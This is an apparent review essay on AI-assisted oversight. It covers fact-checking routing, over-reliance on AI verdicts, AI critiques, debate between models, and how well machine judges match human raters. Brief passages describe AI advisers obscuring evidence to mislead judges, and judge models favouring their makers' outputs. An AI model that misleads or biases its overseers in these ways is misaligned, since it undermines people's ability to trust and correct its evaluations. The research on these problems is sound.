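Raters miss errors partly because they lack the time or knowledge to look for evidence, and an AI system can do some of the searching for them. In rater assistance, the AI shows its findings to a person, who then gives the verdict. In routing, the AI judges every item itself and passes to a person only those it judged with low confidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers will need help of this kind, because people find it harder to supervise a system the further its abilities exceed their own.

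### Sending the least certain cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried both arrangements at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

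The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and kept the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 24 of 32 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.75.

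In the first wave, 475 online workers checked the same sentences without AI help, taking just over two minutes per sentence. The researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the workers' majority verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of workers | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
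| AI rater, with unaided workers judging the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with workers judging the 280 with the help of search results and quotes | 91.3% |

An appendix gives the workers' majority as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but either figure is below the AI's.

Routing works when people do better than the AI on the items they receive:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

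The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the workers' majority on 71.3%, so using the workers' answers for them raises overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Sending every sentence to people would have lowered accuracy, because the AI was right on about 92% of the rest.

People never see the AI's confident mistakes. There were about 125 here, so even perfect human judgment on the 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The gain on new sentences may also be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing what worked best on these. The exact value isn't critical, though, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone.

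### Evidence helps, but verdicts mislead

Jain and colleagues next tested what to show people who judge the uncertain sentences. They divided workers from the same pool into ten groups of about 72, spreading participants from the first wave evenly among them. One group got no help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table shows three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

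| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The bottom row shows over-reliance, which means accepting an AI assistant's verdict when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. Workers who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent this, although that confidence was never above about 62% on these sentences. Workers also over-relied when they saw the verdict and confidence without reasoning. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop could be due to chance.

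This is probably because a verdict with an argument lets people finish the task without reading the quotes, while people given only quotes have to work out the answer themselves. Quotes can also help when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right web page but misread it. Unsorted search results had almost no effect (68.7%), so people seem to have benefited from having the relevant passages picked out for them.

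Routing makes over-reliance more harmful. Suppose a worker is right 86% of the time when the AI is right and 45% when it is wrong, as in the bottom row. On sentences where the AI is right 92% of the time, the worker would be right about 83% of the time. That is much better than unaided workers but still worse than the AI, so there would be no reason to ask the worker. People are useful on the sentences where the AI often fails, but its verdict is also most likely to mislead them there.

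The case for evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but the researchers tested nine forms. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one differing this much from the unaided group. Evidence also didn't significantly outperform most of the other forms.

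One of the nine was a short debate, in which workers saw two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than with no help, though chance could explain the difference. The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI's verdict was right. Workers had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help, and some may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

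### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence test with 264 people to get more ratings per sentence, and let anyone from the earlier experiments take part. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which produced the 91.3% in the first table. But the 89.3% for unaided workers came from the first wave, when people had less practice, so the difference between 89.3% and 91.3% combines the effects of evidence and experience.

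A later wave suggests that experience explains much of it. Unaided workers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% when workers had no help and 90.5% when they had evidence. Showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Perhaps experienced workers had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotes didn't help them much. Whatever the reason, a company that tested an assistant on new raters and then used it for a year could make its raters worse.

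### Do these results apply to harder judging?

The experiment is a good model for checking facts that a web search can settle. A single sentence has few claims, and a short quote may be enough to confirm or refute them. But a long report can leave out the most important finding even if every sentence in it is true. There may be no page to quote for a subtle bug in a program, though a failing test could serve the same purpose.

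The workers also weren't specialists. An expert may be better at spotting a bad argument, or may pay less attention to the AI. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the AI's output and with 10% of its correct judgments. They didn't over-rely on the AI much. They changed their own ratings for 21% of the planted errors, and 17% of those changes went in the wrong direction, so errors misled them in only about 4% of cases. But the AI didn't help them much either, since they changed only 17% of their ratings when it was right.

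On matters of taste, it is harder to call following the AI a mistake, but doing so still changes the result. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts for subjective qualities, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but didn't work any faster. Anyone who uses such labels to learn what people think will partly be measuring what the model suggested.

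### Written critiques

A critique points out possible faults and leaves the rater to decide whether they matter. In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Half the time, the participants also saw up to eight critiques written by an OpenAI language model.

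Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writer had deliberately made hard to find. People found that flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without. They also made more complaints with critiques. Complaints that the summary's writer considered valid rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The share that were valid stayed about the same, at 71% with critiques and 73% without. The increase in complaints is worthwhile for someone who has time to check each one.

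OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, but it also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that didn't exist.

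Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than they did when working alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself but didn't catch more real ones.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. In a separate check without critiques, second raters judged only 6% of "flawless" answers to be seriously flawed. The gap overstates how much critiques improve people's ability to spot problems, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. Some raters may also have accepted criticisms that were wrong. Still, the result shows that a critic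 can direct people to answers worth checking again.

Newer AI critics find a large share of planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which human annotators also find hard to mark. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which accumulate when several systems' reports are combined.

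False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. If one output in 1,000 has a serious fault, and a critic catches every fault but also flags 1% of good outputs, only about 9% of its warnings are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that to 50%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Only 0.6% of its AI evaluators' warnings were real, so people wasted time checking false ones. The company loosened its criteria, chose a suitable model for each check and required several runs to agree before raising a warning. These changes raised the share of real warnings to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a test set of obvious violations. That test doesn't show whether the changes made the evaluators more likely to miss subtler faults.

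### Debate between AI systems

A critique normally attacks the answer, so a rater who hears only the critic may reject good work. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that an honest debater can expose a lie more easily than a dishonest one can defend it. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong about half the time.

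*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of the main tests of debate, both published in 2024. In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, debate without such hidden information didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Both studies found debate better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). That paper also reports that in an earlier study, many human judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

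*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested AI judges on code and logic problems, suggests two further conditions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The first condition may explain why debate failed in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was less accurate on the sentences with low confidence than the people it was supposed to help.

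More recent studies have used people as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, then judged the claims again. The AI systems had access to relevant sources.

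Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% with debate. Sceptics improved with both debate and the adviser, and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

The comparison depends a lot on how often the adviser is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a better adviser, they would be about as accurate as they were with debate when the adviser was right 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be about 79% accurate, and they would do even better by simply believing it. Debate is therefore most attractive when nobody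 knows how reliable the AI is on the question, or when its training may have rewarded misleading people.

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for debates on unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

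The rise looks less impressive because it started below chance. With two possible answers, people who set aside their earlier beliefs and guessed at random would have gone from 41.3% to 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so the 95% confidence interval for the final figure is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. Debate seems to have weakened people's misconceptions, but it isn't clear that it made them good judges of the topic.

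Combining judges' votes worked better. When the researchers grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A developer could send cases where people were less confident to someone with more time, much as Jain and colleagues routed sentences by the AI's confidence.

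### How can designers limit over-reliance?

Explaining an AI's answer often fails to stop people from relying on it too much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI. For example, people can check a maze solution in seconds if the explanation marks the route, but if the explanation is a paragraph defending a medical claim, they still have to look up the facts.

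Withholding the verdict worked best in Jain and colleagues' experiment, at least for less practised raters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a related proposal to show evidence for and against every possible answer without recommending one. It also cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed their sources. Links alone aren't a safeguard, though, because people who don't open them also trust answers with irrelevant citations.

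Another approach is to ask people for a first verdict before showing them any help. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance more dependably than explanations in simple one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such methods failed.

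Giving a verdict before hearing from an AI adviser doesn't protect people from a persuasive one. Everyone in Rahman and colleagues' study gave a first verdict, but in the sessions where a judge started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of judges were still right at the end. A first verdict may protect people more when the AI shows only a brief verdict of its own than when it has three rounds to argue.

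Designers can also make people consider why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced over-reliance in earlier work, but that users often found the most effective methods frustrating. That may be acceptable for paid raters, but ordinary users can switch to a chatbot that doesn't make them do this.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends milder measures, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, to slow people down at important decisions. But Jain and colleagues' workers over-relied on the AI even after seeing several warnings that it could be wrong. When the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of workers who were right at least 80% of the time, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it.

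Asking raters for their own verdict before showing them the AI's is useful even when it doesn't change anyone's mind, because it preserves a judgment that the AI hasn't influenced. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts by characteristics of the speaker, shows annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own. The model sometimes catches clues they overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. An expert can then review the disagreements.

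Keeping the first verdicts also lets researchers measure over-reliance by counting how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. And it gives them labels the AI hasn't influenced, which they can use to evaluate the AI itself. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using labels from people who had seen a model's suggestions raised that model's measured performance on some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

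## How closely do machine judges match human ones?

Machine judges are AI models that score or compare outputs in place of people, and they are popular largely because they are cheap. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) collected 60,000 machine verdicts on chatbot answers for about $157, while an expert reviewer for GDPval needed nearly two hours for one review. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often the machine's verdict differs from a person's, and on whether the differences cancel out over many verdicts.

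### How to prompt a machine judge

Han and Kim told the model that it was an impartial evaluator, then showed it a user's request and two answers without naming the models that wrote them. They asked which answer better served the request. The model wrote up to three sentences of justification and then a verdict of A, B or tie. The researchers submitted each pair twice, swapping the answers' positions, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

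A judge can also score one answer at a time instead of comparing two. This saves work when there are many systems, since ten systems make 45 pairs. For questions with a right answer, the judge's prompt can include a reference solution. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described all three methods and compared an early GPT-4 judge with people.

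### Single items and whole rankings

Item-level agreement is how often the machine judge and a person give the same verdict on the same pair. System-level agreement is how closely their rankings of the systems match after all the verdicts are added up, and it can be much higher.

Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 60% of prompts, and the judge matches each human verdict with probability 0.7. The judge then picks A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts. With 500 randomly drawn prompts, this share has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the judge ranks A first about 96% of the time. The judge disagrees with people on about 150 prompts, but most of these errors cancel out.

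In general, if people prefer A on a share p of prompts and the judge matches them with probability q, then

judge's share for A − ½ = (2q − 1)(p − ½)

Suppose a machine judge has a 70% chance of matching the human preference on each prompt, whichever output people prefer. If people prefer A on 60% of prompts, the judge will prefer it on about 54%, and a test of 500 prompts will rank A first about 96% of the time. If people prefer A on only 52% of prompts, the judge will prefer it on about 50.8%, and the same test will rank A first less than two thirds of the time. Raising that to 96% would take about 12,500 prompts.

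The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to err whichever system people prefer. Suppose instead that the judge is biased toward B's style, and matches people on 90% of the prompts where they prefer B but only 57% of those where they prefer A. Overall agreement is still 70%, but the judge now picks A on 38% of prompts, and adding more prompts only makes it more certain to rank the systems wrongly.

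### The early figures

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

A machine can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each person gives the majority's verdict 90% of the time. Two people then agree on 82% of pairs, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with each of them on 90%. A judge that beats the human rate may therefore still be below the highest agreement possible.

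The test was also fairly easy, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. Agreement was about 70% for models of similar quality and nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. Norman et al. (2026) tested 21 judges, including models from April 2026, and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench.

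The best-known figure for how closely machine and human rankings of models agree comes from ArenaHard. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 demanding requests for it and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The resulting ranking of 20 models cost $20 per model and had a correlation of 0.93 with Arena's. The correlation was 0.99 after the researchers adjusted both rankings for style.

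But even then, the correlation depended on the judge. The unadjusted correlation was only 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a judge can tell the best systems apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that including systems of very different quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't do this. For example, MT-Bench's ranking correlated with Arena's at 0.90, but MT-Bench could confidently separate only 23% of the pairs of models.

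### Five current judges

Han and Kim compared five machine judges with 4,000 votes that Arena's users cast in 2025 on answers from nine models. They used only votes that picked a winner. The nine models make 36 pairs, so a random ranking would agree with the voters' ranking on about 18 of them. The third column is calculated from the judges' kappas and tie rates, assuming that voters picked the left and right answers equally often.

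| Judge | Kappa with voters | Agreement when the judge picks a winner | Pairs of models in the voters' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | about 70% | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | about 69% | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | about 64% | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | about 63% | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | about 54% | 21 of 36 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku behaved much like the judge in the first example, with modest agreement on single votes and a nearly identical ranking. Luna's ranking was close to random. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so it may do better with other settings.

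More verdicts helped only the judges that were already good. On 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, Han and Kim checked how many comparisons machine judges and human voters needed to find the voters' favourite at least 95% of the time. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 comparisons were enough on 22 pairs, whereas 25 human votes were enough on only 15, so good judges can be less noisy than individual voters. Even with 100 comparisons, Opus fell short of 95% on 8 pairs and Luna on 16.

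People who have no human votes often check a machine judge's result by asking a judge from another company. This would have caught most of Luna's mistakes. Luna alone reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree left 8 verdicts, 7 of them right, and no verdict on the other 15 pairs. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other caught no mistakes, because each made only one and it was the same one. Someone who sees only that two judges agree can't tell whether the second judge has helped filter out mistakes or makes the same ones as the first.

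The evidence on panels of judges is mixed. A majority vote of all five judges put 32 pairs in the voters' order, fewer than either of the best two judges did alone. But in 2024, Li and colleagues combined two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the combined ranking matched Arena's better than either judge's own ranking did. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that picks suitable judges for each item. The system tracked human ratings better than the best single judge or a fixed panel did.

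Collecting a small set of human votes on the task is probably more useful than adding a third or fourth machine judge. About 200 votes are usually enough to distinguish a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time from one that agrees 54% of the time.

### Order, length and own output

Researchers measure order bias by swapping the order of two answers and counting how often the judge's verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues made the test hard by using pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of these pairs. The first version of Claude did so on only 24%, because it usually picked whichever answer came first. Han and Kim's judges were consistent on 79% to 89% of pairs, but the answers they compared came from different models and were easier to tell apart.

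Swapping the order of the answers also corrects for position bias. Calling a tie when the verdict changes with the order prevents position from deciding a winner, though it left Han and Kim's judges with ties on 12% to 22% of pairs. Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many judgments, and the bias cancels out over many comparisons. Neither method shows that the remaining verdicts are right, since a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order.

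To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Li and colleagues tested a subtler change on ArenaHard by instructing Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail, which raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. The advantage disappeared with style control, under which the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

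But style control may have overcorrected for formatting. A version of Llama that used more Markdown scored about the same as the ordinary one before the adjustment, and 7 points lower after it. Perhaps its answers were worse and the formatting had made up for it, or the adjustment lowered its score for formatting that hadn't raised it.

A judge's preference for its own output is the hardest of these biases to measure, because outputs also differ in quality. Researchers usually take human votes as the baseline. Arena (2026) reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim measured how much more each judge favoured its maker's models than voters did, compared with the same difference for other companies' models. The advantage was 19 percentage points for Flash-Lite, 17 for Opus and 13 for Sonnet.

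A bias toward their own makers' models can't explain all of the judges' results. Haiku, from Anthropic, put Anthropic's models at a 14-point disadvantage, while Luna, from OpenAI, scored them about 25 points higher than voters did. Excluding each judge's own company would have removed between 31% and 63% of the comparisons without changing Luna's preference for Anthropic's models. A company may also train its judges and chatbots toward the same qualities, some of which may be real merits that voters overlook.

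### Stories by people and by AI

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares human and machine ratings of 200 very short stories. Half came from a Reddit forum where users write stories from prompts. Five AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote the other half, 20 stories each, from different prompts on the same forum.

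One machine judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, without knowing who had written them. In early tests, when the judge gave all its scores at once, the scores for different dimensions rose and fell together, as people's scores can when an overall impression influences them. The researchers therefore asked for each score in a separate conversation.

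The table shows how far the average AI story was ahead of the average human one.

| Dimension | AI lead, rated by people | AI lead, rated by the machine judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | +0.23 | +0.55 |
| Effectiveness | +0.16 | +0.39 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 |
| Flexibility | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |
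| Usefulness | +0.09 | +0.54 |
| Value | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Overall creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |

All eleven leads in the judge's scores were larger than chance would easily explain, but in people's ratings only the leads on authenticity and elaboration were. The lead in overall creativity was about the same size for both, and it was statistically clear for the judge only because the judge's scores hardly varied. They averaged 4.90 for human stories and 5.00 for AI ones.

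The judge gave every AI story a 5 on six of the dimensions, including originality and overall creativity, so its scores could not help someone pick the most creative of four AI drafts. Its scores for human stories varied but agreed only weakly with people's. The rank correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Some of this mismatch comes from the human ratings. Each story had only about two, so even a perfect predictor of readers' average opinion would have correlated imperfectly with them. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and the site offered the stories in Italian and English. Gemini had translated the human stories, so raters who read them in Italian were reading an AI model's prose. If the judge read the English versions, the translation could have hidden a difference in style from these raters that the judge detected.

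Tutone and colleagues call the result self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so any preference would have to be for AI prose in general. The models in Haverals and Martin's experiment showed no such preference when they saw no author labels. Those models compared two passages on how well each matched a given style, which may suit a machine judge better than scoring stories one by one.

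### When ratings of ideas converge

Machine judges have done better with short, practical ideas. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 293 people for ways to save water and solutions to two workplace problems. Three trained evaluators and six inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the creativity of all 1,103 ideas. The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the evaluators' average.

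GPT-4.1 mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the average of the three human evaluators' ratings. The researchers call this moderate, but the evaluators also disagreed with one another. Given their reported level of agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.45), a fourth evaluator's ratings would be expected to correlate with that average at about 0.57. GPT-4.1 mini therefore predicted the panel's average rating nearly as well as another trained person would be expected to.

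Lyu and colleagues think that people and models agree when they apply the same standards. They asked six models how important each of 26 features was to a product's creativity. Earlier research had found that people use all of these features. On average, the models treated 17 as important. Novelty ranked first, and brand, fashionability and mass-market appeal ranked near the bottom. The two models with the broadest standards, GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast, also matched the human evaluators best. Six models are too few to show that breadth was the reason, since they differ in many other ways.

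An experiment with 1,195 people gives stronger evidence. Each participant rated one of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and some saw an extra sentence about its context, such as its brand or how fashionable it was. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average and left the models' ratings almost unchanged. Sentences about fashionability raised people's ratings by 0.33 points. Other kinds of context can affect models, since author labels swayed models more than they swayed people in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

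Ignoring the brand helps when the aim is to find original ideas from unknown inventors, but it's a drawback for a company that wants to know how customers will react. The models also gave little weight to feasibility. That is worrying for anyone who wants to use a machine to screen research proposals, because human reviewers have already overrated AI proposals that turned out to be impractical.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's scores may not follow its stated standards. These six models put novelty first in their stated standards, but Llama's creativity scores in the story experiment were most closely related to elaboration.

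### Are people the right standard?

All these comparisons count a machine judge as wrong when it disagrees with people, even though people miss errors, reward confident wording and disagree with each other. Three of Han and Kim's judges all disagreed with the voter on 16% of the votes where each of them picked a winner. If the judges' disagreements with voters were independent, this would have happened on 3.5% of those votes. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have picked an answer that most readers would consider worse, but it's impossible to tell which with only one vote per comparison.

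The same doubt applies to the ranking of the judges. Opus is a much more capable model than Haiku, but it agreed with voters less often. It may have given more weight to correctness and less to presentation, in which case ranking judges by their agreement with voters places the better judge lower.

When a task has answers that can be checked independently, researchers can score both the machine and the person against them. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI rater was right more often than the workers. If the study had used the workers' verdicts as the standard, it would have marked many of the AI's correct answers wrong.

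Machine judges have also done badly when checked against known correct answers. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems by itself, but the answer it was judging misled it. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6, although it often copied the mistake into its own working. When it solved the problem before seeing any answers, and its solution was then included in the prompt, it failed in only 3. In *JudgeBench* (2024), which uses pairs of answers with one objectively correct answer in each, a judge built on GPT-4o scored 57%, barely better than guessing. Today's models can solve many more such problems, so they should be better at judging the answers, but a convincing wrong answer may still mislead them.

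Researchers could use the same approach on Arena's votes. When Opus and a voter disagree on a request about mathematics or code, they could run tests to see which of them picked the correct answer. If Opus was usually right, its low agreement with voters would count in its favour on such requests.

When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, people found the reasons sensible 75% of the time and were willing to change their own verdict 34% of the time. We could check whether those changes were improvements if the question were factual, but no such test exists for matters of taste, such as which of two stories is more moving. In those cases, people may have reconsidered their verdict or just been swayed by a persuasive argument.

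In matters of taste, researchers can measure how well a machine judge predicts the preferences of a particular group. Its predictions will be best where the group's members agree. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators agreed closely (κ = 0.80), and 27 of 54 machine judges agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Readers of fiction agree much less, and literary experts and lay readers seem to want different things. A publisher who wants a machine to choose among drafts should therefore test it on ratings from the book's intended readers, with enough ratings per draft to show which preferences those readers share.

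## Who should generate and who should select?

A person and an AI system working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two. It tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something.

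One likely reason is that the person usually had the final say. People who are less accurate than the AI, and can't tell when it is wrong, will overrule it in cases where it is right.

Most of those AI systems are now obsolete, and very few of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 later studies of creative work, many of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. AI alone did about as well as people alone, and people who had help from AI did better than people who didn't, by 0.27 standard deviations. Neither meta-analysis shows which part of the work a person should keep.

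### Four ways to divide the work

If one party produces the options and one party chooses among them, there are four possible arrangements.

| | A person selects | A machine selects |
|---|---|---|
| A person generates | An editor chooses among writers' stories | Software screens proposals for a grant |
| A machine generates | A user picks one of four AI drafts | One AI system writes and another accepts or rejects |

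In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested something close to all four in a single task: reproducing pictures of ten animals in SVG, a language that describes drawings in code. GPT-5 always wrote the code. In each round, an instructor said what to change. From the third round on, a selector first chose between the two latest versions. People or GPT-5 filled each role for 15 rounds, and other people then rated how closely the drawings resembled the pictures.

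The table shows the average ratings near the end. The two approximate figures come from subtracting the differences that the researchers reported.

| | A person selects | GPT-5 selects |
|---|---|---|
| A person instructs | about 2.70 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 instructs | 2.27 | about 1.68 |

When people gave the instructions, replacing the human selector with GPT-5 raised the rating slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. With human instructions and no selector, the rating fell to 2.26. When GPT-5 gave the instructions, a human selector raised the rating by 0.59.

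GPT-5 may have been bad at selecting from its own work because it couldn't detect its flaws. When asked to rate the drawings, it gave about the same marks to those people had guided and those it had guided itself, although people saw a clear difference. Its instructions also averaged 755 words, compared with 18 for people, but limiting them to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help.

The task was unusual because there was a picture to copy. The instructor only had to notice how the drawing differed from the picture, which people do easily. Someone writing a story or a business plan has no such target. The result may also be temporary, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached 2.25 when it filled both roles, much closer to the human result than GPT-5 was.

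### Business ideas, proposals and practical problems

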